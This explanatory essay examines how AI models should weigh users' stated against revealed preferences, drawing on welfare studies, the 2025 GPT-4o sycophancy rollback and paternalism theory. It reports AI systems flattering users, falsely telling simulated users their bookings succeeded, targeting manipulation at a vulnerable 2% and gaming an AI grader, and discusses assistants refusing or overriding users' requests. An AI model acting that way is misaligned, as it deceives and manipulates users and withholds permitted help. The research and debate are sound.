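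To check whether people knew what was good for them but expected to give in to temptation, the researchers also asked some respondents which option they would want themselves to choose. In 28% of cases this differed from what they thought they would choose, much as Sunday's instruction differs from the evening requests. The main results held without these cases. When the researchers asked the Cornell students about any reversals between choice and happiness, only 7% called them mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret them.

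Many people, then, probably know they are giving up some happiness for other things they care about. If so, the student could be happier on evenings with solutions and still be right to want hints. The study can't rule out that people overrate money and status without realizing it, since they would not report a mistake they hadn't noticed. The choices were also hypothetical, and people were predicting their happiness, not reporting it afterwards. A fifth of the Cornell students admitted trying to make their answers consistent, so the true rate of agreement may be below 83%.

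The results also depend on which well-being question people are asked. In the sample from a doctor's waiting room in Denver, expected life satisfaction explained 65% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 55% for how happy they expected to feel during a typical week. People's judgments of their own lives also shift with whatever they are thinking about, so well-being reports do not fully avoid the problem of context. A student who has just spent an hour stuck on a proof, for example, may rate life as a whole lower than they would at breakfast.

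Researchers sometimes estimate the dollar value of a good by dividing its effect on reported well-being by the effect of a dollar. Suppose an extra hour of sleep raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points and an extra $10,000 a year raises it by 0.1. The sleep is then worth $20,000 a year. Benjamin and colleagues found that money counted for more in people's choices than in their predictions of happiness. If it counted for twice as much, choices would imply a value of only $10,000 for the same hour. A valuation based on well-being may therefore be higher than one based on willingness to pay, even without measurement error.

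### Choosing between whole lives

People rarely face a clear choice between, say, a longer life and a richer one, so it is hard to learn from their behavior how they value such things. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) instead used stories of a few paragraphs, each describing a fictional person's career, family, hobbies and death. They randomly varied details such as income and age at death, showed people two stories at a time, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They analyzed almost 30,000 choices by 2,907 Americans, and gave the same pairs to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, with instructions to answer as an American adult.

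Two people who saw the same pair agreed about 61% of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a randomly chosen person more often, about 66% of the time when it answered immediately and 68% when it reasoned first. This is partly because people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for this noise, the researchers estimate that the model identified the majority's preference in 86% to 92% of pairs.

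When the model answered without reasoning first, the income its answers traded for a longer life or for less hardship at work was within 50% of the human figure. The gap grew to between 50% and 150% when it reasoned first, even though it predicted individual choices slightly better. The researchers suggest that such tradeoffs may rely more on feeling than on deliberation.

These are still stated choices between imaginary lives, not reports from people who lived them. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they can't yet be certain whether a model recovers people's preferences or copies their biases. The model may also add biases of its own. The order of the stories affected people's choices somewhat, though it has no bearing on anyone's welfare. It affected GPT-5.4's immediate answers about five times as much, in the opposite direction. Random ordering keeps this from distorting the averages, but it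 wouldn't protect an assistant that asked a model only once which of two outcomes was better for its user.

The results also describe people in general rather than individuals. The researchers estimate that, in an average pair of lives, about 20% of people truly prefer the one that the majority would turn down. Giving the model a respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children did not meaningfully improve its predictions, and neither did adding their answers to eight questions about work, money, risk and similar matters. A model might therefore help estimate how much sleep most students would trade for a better exam result, but it could not reliably predict whether a particular student would make that trade.

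## How optimizing either signal can manipulate the user

An assistant's replies can change what a user wants, or what the user says and does, though the methods described so far mostly treat preferences as fixed. A developer who trains on the user's ratings or behavior may then reward the assistant for causing the change. Suppose the assistant praises a user's essays, and the user comes to enjoy the praise, gives higher ratings and returns more often. The developer's system counts both as success and trains the assistant to praise more. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, including changing the user.

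### Judging by earlier or later preferences

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with a case much like the student's. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Afterwards, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

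Most training methods assume that a person has fixed values. Carroll and colleagues instead let the values depend on the person's state of mind, which the assistant can affect. A developer then has to decide whether to judge the assistant by the user's values at the beginning, at each moment, or at the end.

Suppose an assistant comments on 100 of a writer's drafts. At first, the writer values each frank criticism at 5 and each piece of praise at 3. If the assistant always praises, the value of criticism falls to 2 and the value of praise rises to 9 after the 50th draft. If it always criticizes, the values don't change.

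| Preferences used for scoring | Always criticize | Always praise |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 100 × 5 = 500 | 100 × 3 = 300 |
| Current at each draft | 100 × 5 = 500 | 50 × 3 + 50 × 9 = 600 |
| Final | 100 × 5 = 500 | 100 × 9 = 900 |

The praise is good by the writer's final preferences but bad by the initial ones. If the developer uses current preferences, the result depends on how many drafts are scored. Praise is behind for the first 50 drafts, catches up at the 75th and leads from then on. These totals also assume that a point means the same thing before and after the change, which is doubtful if the writer has simply become more generous with ratings.

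A similar example in the paper concerns Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 each time after that, so influencing him produces a net gain by the third step. Counting fewer steps would remove that incentive but create others. For instance, it could favor clickbait, which gets attention at once, because the count would end before the user lost trust.

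Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize engagement over time are in effect judged by current preferences. The usual way of training language models on human comparisons is closer to using final preferences, because people judge a reply after reading it. This training therefore rewards replies that win the reader over by flattery or by leaving something out.

Using initial preferences would uphold Sunday's instruction. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developer recorded his preferences, the assistant would have a reason to keep him believing them, and to pull him back if he began to doubt. Using initial preferences also doesn't remove the incentive to change people. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An assistant that served his original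 ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

Influence can also be welcome. Suppose a student values solutions at 5 and hints at 3, and after months of hints values solutions at 2 and hints at 9. The arithmetic is the same as in the writer's case, but most people would call this good teaching. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a different story with Bob's numbers could make the influence seem desirable, so a formula based only on the numbers can't distinguish the two cases.

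Carroll and colleagues propose allowing influence only if the user would be at least as well off as without the assistant, judged by every set of values the user might come to have. Suppose the writer would otherwise show the drafts to a friend who praises half and criticizes half. The friend's feedback is worth an average of 4 points a draft by the writer's initial values and 5.5 by the later ones. An assistant that praises more often than the friend does worse by the initial values, and one that praises less often does worse by the later ones. Only an assistant that also praises exactly half the drafts passes, and the writer has no reason to use it. In two of the paper's own examples, the only acceptable policy is also to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and concluded that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical.

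### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users had preferred the new version in tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains its models with several reward signals, which score responses on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, made changes to memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

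The engineers made many versions of the update. They A/B tested a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, giving different versions to small groups of users and comparing how the groups responded. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

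OpenAI also had a team called Model Behavior try out each version, in what the company calls a "vibe check". The team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and its other tests looked good. It chose to follow the users' apparent approval over the testers' impressions.

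The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI says the model was also validating users' doubts, fueling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions it gives the model before each conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

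The rollback did not remove the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". Going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

OpenAI's accounts of the cause differ a little. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI was more cautious in its longer report of May 2, saying that each of the changes may have contributed. It also said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this was true in general.

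In this case, the users' ratings and their behavior agreed. Flattery can raise both ratings and return visits, so their agreement doesn't rule it out, even though the two measures have different weaknesses.

The tests don't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's preferences, because the users who tried HH may have liked praise all along. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August with GPT-5, which was less validating, some users complained that the new model was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. Months of warm replies may have taught them to want warmth, or ChatGPT may have attracted people who already wanted it. To find out, OpenAI would have needed to measure users' preferences before and after they used ChatGPT, and compare them with the preferences of similar people who used a less agreeable version.

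Sycophancy can be much more serious than an irritating compliment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. We can't tell from a list of cases how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. ChatGPT was also sycophantic for much longer than the few days that HH was live. In a monthlong study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

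### What OpenAI changed, and sycophancy scores since

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and block a launch over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. GPT-5 scored much lower on sycophancy than GPT-4o. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, a page on the benchmark-results site Wizwand, lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for the main GPT-5 model and 4 for the version that reasons before answering.

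OpenAI also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help against flattery that people soon tire of, but it would not help the writer in the example above, who becomes more satisfied with praise over time. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period also gives the assistant more time to benefit from having changed someone's tastes.

The commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

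The evidence published in 2026 is limited. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. The writer who values frank criticism wouldn't want those either, so a low sycophancy score is not enough by itself.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report from September, none of the headings in the first nine sections mentions sycophancy. The closest topics are mental health conversations with simulated users and whether the model deceives people. OpenAI reports that Astra outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of its tests for teenage users, including emotional reliance. Since each company designs its own tests, we can't use these results to determine which company's models flatter people least.

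Companies can also have AI systems grade a model's replies, but the model may then learn to produce what the grader rates highly rather than what the user wants. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra seemed very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which might not be what the user intended. Altman said OpenAI would prioritize making its next models nicer to work with. If OpenAI measures niceness by users' ratings, it will face the problem of April 2025 again.

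### Experiments with simulated users

About five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations that training on users' approval could produce behavior much worse than flattery. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, had it talk to more simulated users, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

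The experiment used about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds. Some users wanted support for a harmful habit, some asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, some raised political questions, and some wanted to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The model learned to encourage the habits, to leave out the risks of the harmful actions and to agree with extreme political views. Because users couldn't see the booking error, it also learned to tell them that their bookings had succeeded. These behaviors appeared after only a few rounds of training.

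Every simulated user in these runs rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the experiment on harmful habits with a population in which only 2% of users did. The model learned to recognize those users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Paid raters are partly protected from this because the model usually has no information about them. But an assistant with memory stores details about its user, and those that help it adapt to the student could also reveal that the student rewards flattery.

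Two remedies had limited success. Adding standard safety examples didn't reduce the harmful habits much, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, and it stopped the trained model from lying about bookings. But the trained model learned instead to talk users out of booking, with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

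When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't prove intent. But it does mean that an assistant's claim to have acted for the student's own good is weak evidence that it did.

The simulated feedback was not typical of real users, and the researchers argue only that some real people would give similar feedback. Kirk and colleagues found that sycophancy rose after training on real people's ratings, a similar but much milder effect.

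### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

A system can also learn the wrong thing from an attempt to help. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyzes an experiment that a large Chinese short-video platform ran for about a week in the spring of 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late and they should go to sleep. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the platform made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. It stopped the boost once a user had received one of them, so the boost affected at most one of the roughly 400 videos that the platform serves a typical user in a day.

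In a sample of 200,000 people, 18% of those in the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. During the campaign, the treatment group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks later, long after the boost ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos and related content. It rarely showed them such videos, so it got little evidence to correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender updated its estimate of what these users liked. Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in their recommendations was about 4% higher, and the share of videos about books was 2% lower. The largest gains were in categories that had tended to appear alongside celebrity content before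 the campaign.

If this explanation is right, the recommender learned what would keep users watching, and their tastes did not change. Luo and colleagues can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the platform, but the treatment group did not watch more live streams, which the recommender didn't control. The study did not measure welfare, so some users may have been glad of the better videos. But the campaign was meant to get people to bed, and it had the opposite effect because the recommender chose what to show next based on how they responded to a plea to stop watching.

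An assistant could make the same mistake with the student. Suppose it tries to help by sending a friendly message at eleven to suggest a break, and the student stays to chat. If the developer's system counts longer conversations as success, the assistant will learn to send more of these messages.

### Changing what people say they want

If designers distrust behavior and score an assistant only by how well it satisfies the user's stated preferences, the assistant can still influence those preferences. Cheap talk scripts show that wording can shift people's answers even in careful surveys. Researchers use the scripts to make answers more accurate, but an assistant trained to satisfy stated preferences would benefit from any wording that produced preferences it could easily satisfy.

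The assistant can do this with a leading question. At eleven at night, it could ask, "You seem to prefer full solutions. Shall I give you those from now on?" Or it could ask on Sunday afternoon, "You wanted to work problems out yourself. Is that still right?" A tired student might well say yes to the first question and, after a night's sleep, yes to the second, and be sincere both times. If the developer penalizes the assistant whenever a reply conflicts with a standing instruction, the assistant can easily avoid the penalty by asking the first question, because a yes removes the instruction.

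The simulated booking agent did something similar. It could not get the user a ticket, so it tried to make the user want one less. If the user then said they no longer wanted to go to New York, a record of their stated preferences would show no failure.

Suggested wording is useful because, as Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment showed, people struggle to describe their own preferences and a model can often do it better. But many people would probably accept whatever draft they were offered, just as many employees kept whichever default their retirement plan set. Suppose an assistant drafts a preference profile for each of 100 students. Sixty accept any reasonable draft, 30 make sure their profile asks for hints, and 10 make sure it asks for solutions. If every draft asks for hints, 90 of the final profiles will ask for hints, but if every draft asks for solutions, 70 will ask for solutions.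 Either way, the developer can report that a large majority of students approved the assistant's approach.

The assistant's score can also depend on the draft. Suppose it gives satisfactory solutions 95% of the time but satisfactory hints only 70% of the time, because its hints often give too much away. With drafts that ask for hints, it satisfies 90 × 0.70 + 10 × 0.95, or about 73, of the 100 students' profiles. With drafts that ask for solutions, it satisfies 70 × 0.95 + 30 × 0.70, or about 88. The score rises by 15 points even though neither the hints nor the solutions have improved.

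Letting users correct such a profile, as ChatGPT does with its memory summary, protects only those who check it carefully, because everyone else leaves it in place as they do other defaults. A designer could reduce the problem by leaving the box blank at first, or by showing the student two differently worded drafts to choose from.

### Detecting the influence

Some kinds of influence are much easier to detect than others.

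| Kind of influence | What would reveal it | Why it may be missed |
|---|---|---|
| Lying about a finished task | The record of what the tool did | The user can't see the record |
| Flattering everyone | A standard sycophancy test | Nobody runs one before launch |
| Flattering a vulnerable few | The same request sent with different user descriptions | Averages hide a small group |
| Leading questions and suggested wording | Random variation in the question or draft | Each message looks reasonable by itself |
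| A recommender learning from an intervention | A control group followed for weeks | The test ends too soon |
| Gradually changing a user's tastes | A similar group without the assistant, followed for months | Few products have such a group |

A leading question is text an auditor can read, while a feed influences people partly through what it leaves out. But reading the text isn't always enough to catch the influence. Williams and colleagues' filter could read every message to the booking customers and still let the discouraging remarks through. A question about the weather in New York is harmless in most conversations. It becomes suspicious only when the assistant asks it mainly after a booking has failed. To notice that pattern, an auditor has to compare many conversations and know what the tool did.

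Influence aimed at a few people is also hard to find because a sample of users can miss them. If 2% of users receive manipulative replies, a random sample of 50 users has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰). Ordinary tests may do even worse, because their questions lack the personal details that trigger the behavior. Williams and colleagues found that the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training. The targeting showed up when the model received the same request from a user described as independent and from one described as easily led.

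For changes in taste, Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe this for a single student, who can't spend the same term both with and without the assistant. A company could estimate it on average by randomly giving some students a plainer version and asking both groups the same questions for several months. But the comparison would show influence whether the assistant taught students to enjoy hard problems or to enjoy being told they were brilliant. To help tell these apart, the company could ask students at the start of the term, before the assistant can influence their answers, which of these changes they would welcome.

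## When an assistant may override a user's choices

Suppose the student says at the start of term that they want to learn to enjoy hard problems. That gives the assistant a reason to hold back the solution when the student asks for it at eleven at night. Whether the reason is good enough depends on what we think of paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for their own good.

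### The objection from paternalism

The student is asking for something legal that affects nobody else. If an assistant refuses because of Sunday's instruction and claims that it is only obeying the student, it is presenting its own judgments as the student's. The assistant, not the student, decided that Sunday's instruction covered this problem, that tonight's request was a lapse and not a change of mind, and that the earlier instruction should prevail.

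An appeal to what the student would want on reflection is even easier to abuse, because the student may never have said it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* that anyone who claims to know a person's "real" self can ignore what the person wants and call the result freedom. The student can't refute such a claim, since the assistant can attribute any protest to tiredness. More data on the student's behavior won't settle the matter, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't show which choices are mistakes. A developer who misjudges late-night requests also affects everyone who makes them, not just one pupil as a human tutor would.

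The main reply is that ignoring the instruction also overrides the student, who asked for help in keeping to a plan. An assistant that always gives in treats that plan as if it didn't count. Following a user's behavior against their words can be just as condescending. If the assistant quietly starts offering solutions because it thinks eight requests show what the student is "really" like, it again replaces the student's judgment with its own, and the student may not notice.

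John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives a partial answer. Mill would let us seize someone who is about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them, because they don't want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk of falling, we should warn them and let them decide, unless they are a child or in no state to reflect. By this standard, if a student thinks that reading a proof teaches as much as writing one, the assistant may tell them that this is probably wrong. If the student knows that reading probably teaches less and still wants the proof, the assistant may not withhold it. Mill's exception for people who can't reflect might cover some tired users, though most tired people can still understand a warning.

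### Ways to intervene

An assistant that doubts a request has several options short of refusing it.

| What the assistant does | What happens on Tuesday night | Cost to a student who really wants the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | It gives only hints, however often the student asks | No solution from this assistant |
| Delays | It gives the solution after ten minutes | Ten minutes |
| Reminds | It mentions Sunday's instruction and gives the solution | A sentence to read |
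| Asks | It offers a choice between a hint and the solution | One more message |
| Changes a default | It starts with a hint unless the student specifies a full solution | A few more words, if the student knows the option exists |

Only a refusal withholds the solution entirely, but it isn't necessarily the most powerful of the five. In the retirement plans described earlier, at least half the employees kept whichever default they were given. A student who is refused knows that the assistant has overruled them and can go to another chatbot, but one who gets a hint by default may never think about the default.

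Reminders are the least intrusive, but by the tenth evening the student will probably skip or resent them. A delay gives the student time to make progress or go to bed, but it is more annoying than it looks in the table because the student knows the assistant could answer at once.

### Better off by whose judgment?

Thaler and Sunstein's nudges change people's behavior in predictable ways without forbidding any option or significantly changing its price. They are supposed to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This is an answer to the objection that nudges are paternalistic, because the person still chooses the goal and the nudge only helps them reach it. A navigation app is an easy case, since drivers know where they want to go.

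The student's judgment depends on when we ask. They favor hints on Sunday and solutions at eleven on Tuesday. By Wednesday morning they may regret the solution, and after the exam they may think that none of it mattered much. The test doesn't specify which of these judgments to use.

Sunstein took up this ambiguity in a 2018 exchange with the economist Robert Sugden. He thought the test works well when people have clear preferences beforehand or recognize that they have a self-control problem. But he accepted that it may not give a single answer when people would be content with either outcome, or when the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. After a term of either hints or solutions, the student might be glad to have had the kind of help they got, so both policies would pass the test.

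*AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes a similar problem with film recommendations. A service that wrongly predicts that a viewer likes a certain type of film could correct the prediction, or it could keep recommending such films until the viewer gets used to them and starts to like them. The prediction would then be accurate, although it was wrong when the service made it. An assistant that acts for months on a guess about what the student would endorse on reflection could make its guess come true in the same way.

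Villiger also argues that some choices have no answer for an AI system to predict. In easy choices, a person could in principle rank the options, and AI can help them rank faster and more accurately. In hard choices, the best options are "on a par", so there is no ranking to find, although talking to an assistant may help someone commit to one of them. In transformative choices, people can't know beforehand how much they would value an option, and Villiger argues that AI can't predict this either because the relevant data don't exist.

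Whether to get a hint for question four is probably an easy choice. How much sleep to give up for a better mark may be a hard one, and whether to become a mathematician is plausibly transformative. Villiger assumes a rational user and an AI system that draws correct conclusions from the available data, so a more capable model would not remove these limits. This is a problem for paternalists, who are most tempted to intervene in large decisions, where an assistant has the least basis for claiming that the user will later be grateful.

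### Sugden's alternative

Sugden thinks we should stop trying to decide which of a person's judgments counts. He proposed an opportunity criterion in a 2004 paper and developed it in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He uses it to assess an arrangement by what people could get if they chose to, whatever they turn out to want, so their preferences don't have to be consistent. A student who can get either a hint or a solution with one message has more opportunity than a student who can get only one of them, even if the first student asks for different things on different days.

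Sugden describes a responsible person as someone who treats their past, present and future choices as equally their own. On this view, a student who asks for the solution on Tuesday does not wrong the person they were on Sunday. Even if the student regrets reading it, as people often regret their choices, nobody needed to stop them.

This criterion protects the student from an overconfident assistant, but it gives a designer little help with the details. The assistant has to offer something first, and the criterion can't determine what, because either order leaves the same options open. Adding options can also make people less likely to choose at all, as happened in the retirement plans with more funds. And the criterion gives no weight to a person's wish for fewer options, which the student expressed on Sunday.

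Sugden, Thaler and Sunstein mostly had in mind governments, employers and shops, which arrange choices for people who never asked them to. An assistant works for one person, who can tell it how much interference they want. If the student has asked it to be strict, it has permission to interfere that a cafeteria manager lacks.

### Binding a later self

People sometimes restrict their own future choices on purpose, which is called precommitment. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and tells them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

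Some people want to restrict their own future choices. The economists Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen, and 28% accepted. Such commitments can backfire. In a later experiment in the Philippines, Anett John let people choose their own savings plan and their own penalty for breaking it, and 55% of those who signed up broke it and paid. People who know they have a self-control problem can still misjudge its size.

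So an earlier instruction shouldn't prevail just because the user was calm when they gave it. On Sunday the student didn't feel the effort of the problems. That makes Sunday's choice more reliable if fatigue distorts Tuesday's, but not if the problems turn out to take fifty minutes instead of ten. The case for following Sunday's instruction would be stronger if the student had already tried an evening of hints and had said what the assistant should do if they later asked for answers. The instruction should also be limited to the student's own affairs and have an end date. "Don't give me answers" meets few of these conditions. A better instruction would be "Until the exam, give me only hints on new problems, even if I ask for the solution."

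The user must also be able to cancel such an instruction. Mill thought that nobody could validly sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would give up the freedom that was supposed to justify it. An instruction about homework that the student could never cancel would have a milder form of the same defect, though one that the student could cancel instantly would serve only as a reminder.

One compromise is to let the student cancel the instruction at any time but have the cancellation take effect the next day. In the earlier present-bias example, solving a problem took 4 units of effort and brought a benefit of 6 a day later, and the student counted anything in the future at half its value. On Tuesday night, solving that night's problem is worth −4 + 3 = −1, so the student would cancel if that worked at once. With the delay, canceling can affect only Wednesday's problem, which on Tuesday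 night is worth −2 + 3 = +1, so the student leaves the instruction in place.

A second student, without present bias, might have decided that the practice is worth only 3. Solving a problem is worth −4 + 3 = −1 to this student, whether tonight or tomorrow, so the student cancels. Both students would have made the same request on Tuesday night, but their different responses to the delay distinguish them. However, the second student has to put up with one more evening of hints. The example also assumes that being tired doesn't change how the student thinks about tomorrow, and that the student doesn't get the solution from another chatbot.

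### What OpenAI and Anthropic prescribe

If a student asks an assistant for hints only and later asks for the solution, the student gets it under the rule described earlier, that a user's later instruction replaces an earlier one. The result can differ when a developer sets the restriction. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) describes a developer who tells a math tutor for a ninth grader to give hints but not the solution. When the student tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, OpenAI wants it to keep giving hints, because developers outrank users.

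OpenAI asks models to consider people's longer-term aims and to assume by default that users want to learn and improve. If a conversation seems to conflict with a user's broader goals, the model should "briefly and respectfully note this discrepancy" and then accept the user's decision. This is only a guideline, and a user's history can override it, so a student who has dismissed eight reminders may have implicitly turned them off.

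In one OpenAI example, a user who has said they are saving for a home asks for a resignation letter because they are quitting tomorrow. In OpenAI's preferred reply, the assistant holds off on drafting the letter, brings up the home and suggests alternatives. OpenAI counts simply writing the letter as a violation. This seems to go further than a brief note. A draft does no harm until the user sends it, so the assistant could have written the letter and mentioned the home in the same reply.

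OpenAI is stricter about agents that act on a user's behalf. These agents need an agreed scope with an end time, and they may not exceed it without approval, even when they expect that doing so would benefit the user. Such a scope is much like a good precommitment.

User history can also change OpenAI's defaults. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), context can shift a default such as tone, but only an explicit instruction should shift one such as truthfulness, so that the change stays visible. This rule covers OpenAI's defaults and does not settle whether a user's habits can gradually weaken the user's own instructions.

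OpenAI doesn't leave the choice about emotional reliance to the user. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a section, added in October 2025, discouraging language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Because the section has the highest level of authority, even an adult who knowingly wants a chatbot to replace their friends can't turn it off. In December 2025, OpenAI added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, which fits Mill's exception for children.

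OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgment where their instructions don't address the situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how memories and past conversations should inform a model's view of what people want. The model's memories of the student would include both Sunday's instruction and the eight requests. OpenAI also wants models to strengthen people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves", but here a hint would better help the student understand, while giving the solution would respect the student's choice.

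Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model what to do in difficult cases.

Anthropic relies less on ranking instructions and more on judgment. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to weigh a user's immediate desires, final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. It accepts reliance that "a person would endorse on reflection", so Claude need not teach programming to someone who asks for code. But it makes an exception for people who have said they want to get better at something themselves, as the student has.

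That favors the hint. However, Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives, and how to do one's homework is surely such a decision. They warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and they want Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but the student's request is clear, even though it contradicts an earlier one.

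Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules, but think rules make more sense when individual judgment may not be robust enough. That reason would apply to the student, since someone whose judgment fails late at night could want a rule. Yet Anthropic, like OpenAI, gives the power to set such rules more clearly to businesses than to users, and businesses can prevent users from changing how Claude behaves.

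Both companies reject engagement as a goal in itself. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended, as happened with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI's approach is more predictable for the student, who would get the solution, perhaps with a reminder. Anthropic's approach gives the model more reason to hesitate before providing it.

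### Five rules and two users

We can compare some simple rules by applying them to the student and to a manager whose words and behavior conflict in a different way. The manager asks for long, formal email replies, both in the settings and in each request, but always cuts the drafts to a few lines before sending them.

| Rule | Student | Manager |
|---|---|---|
| The newest request wins | Solution | Long draft |
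| The standing instruction binds until revoked | Hint | Long draft |
| Behavior wins | Solution | Short draft |
| Ask the user | Probably the solution, after a question each night | Whatever the manager says, after one question |
| Follow what the user would endorse on reflection | A hint, if the requests are lapses | A short draft, if the manager is correcting the length |

Following the newest request is predictable and keeps the user in control, but it makes precommitment impossible. It also means following behavior in the student's case and the stated preference in the manager's, so it doesn't really settle which signal is better.

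If the assistant follows the standing instruction over a newer request, it protects a student who has lapsed but frustrates one who is checking finished work or has changed their mind. The effect of this rule depends on what counts as revoking the instruction. If "just give me the answer" is enough, the rule gives the same result as following the newest request. If the student has to open the settings page, some students will be stuck with an instruction they forgot they wrote.

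If the assistant always follows behavior, it may give the student a solution even on one of the two evenings when they want a hint, because they usually choose solutions. The manager's cuts are consistent and deliberate, which makes the rule more plausible there, but they show how long the manager wants the email to be, not how long the draft should be. Some people find it easier to delete than to write, and like having plenty to choose from. If the manager always removes the same opening pleasantries, the assistant can probably leave them out. If the manager keeps a different part each time, the long draft is useful because it gives them a choice.

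Asking works well for the manager, who can explain this in one sentence that applies to all later emails. It works less well for the student, who will probably confirm the request if asked at eleven at night. Asking every night would also be tiresome, and OpenAI warns that repeated requests for confirmation can lead users to approve everything out of habit.

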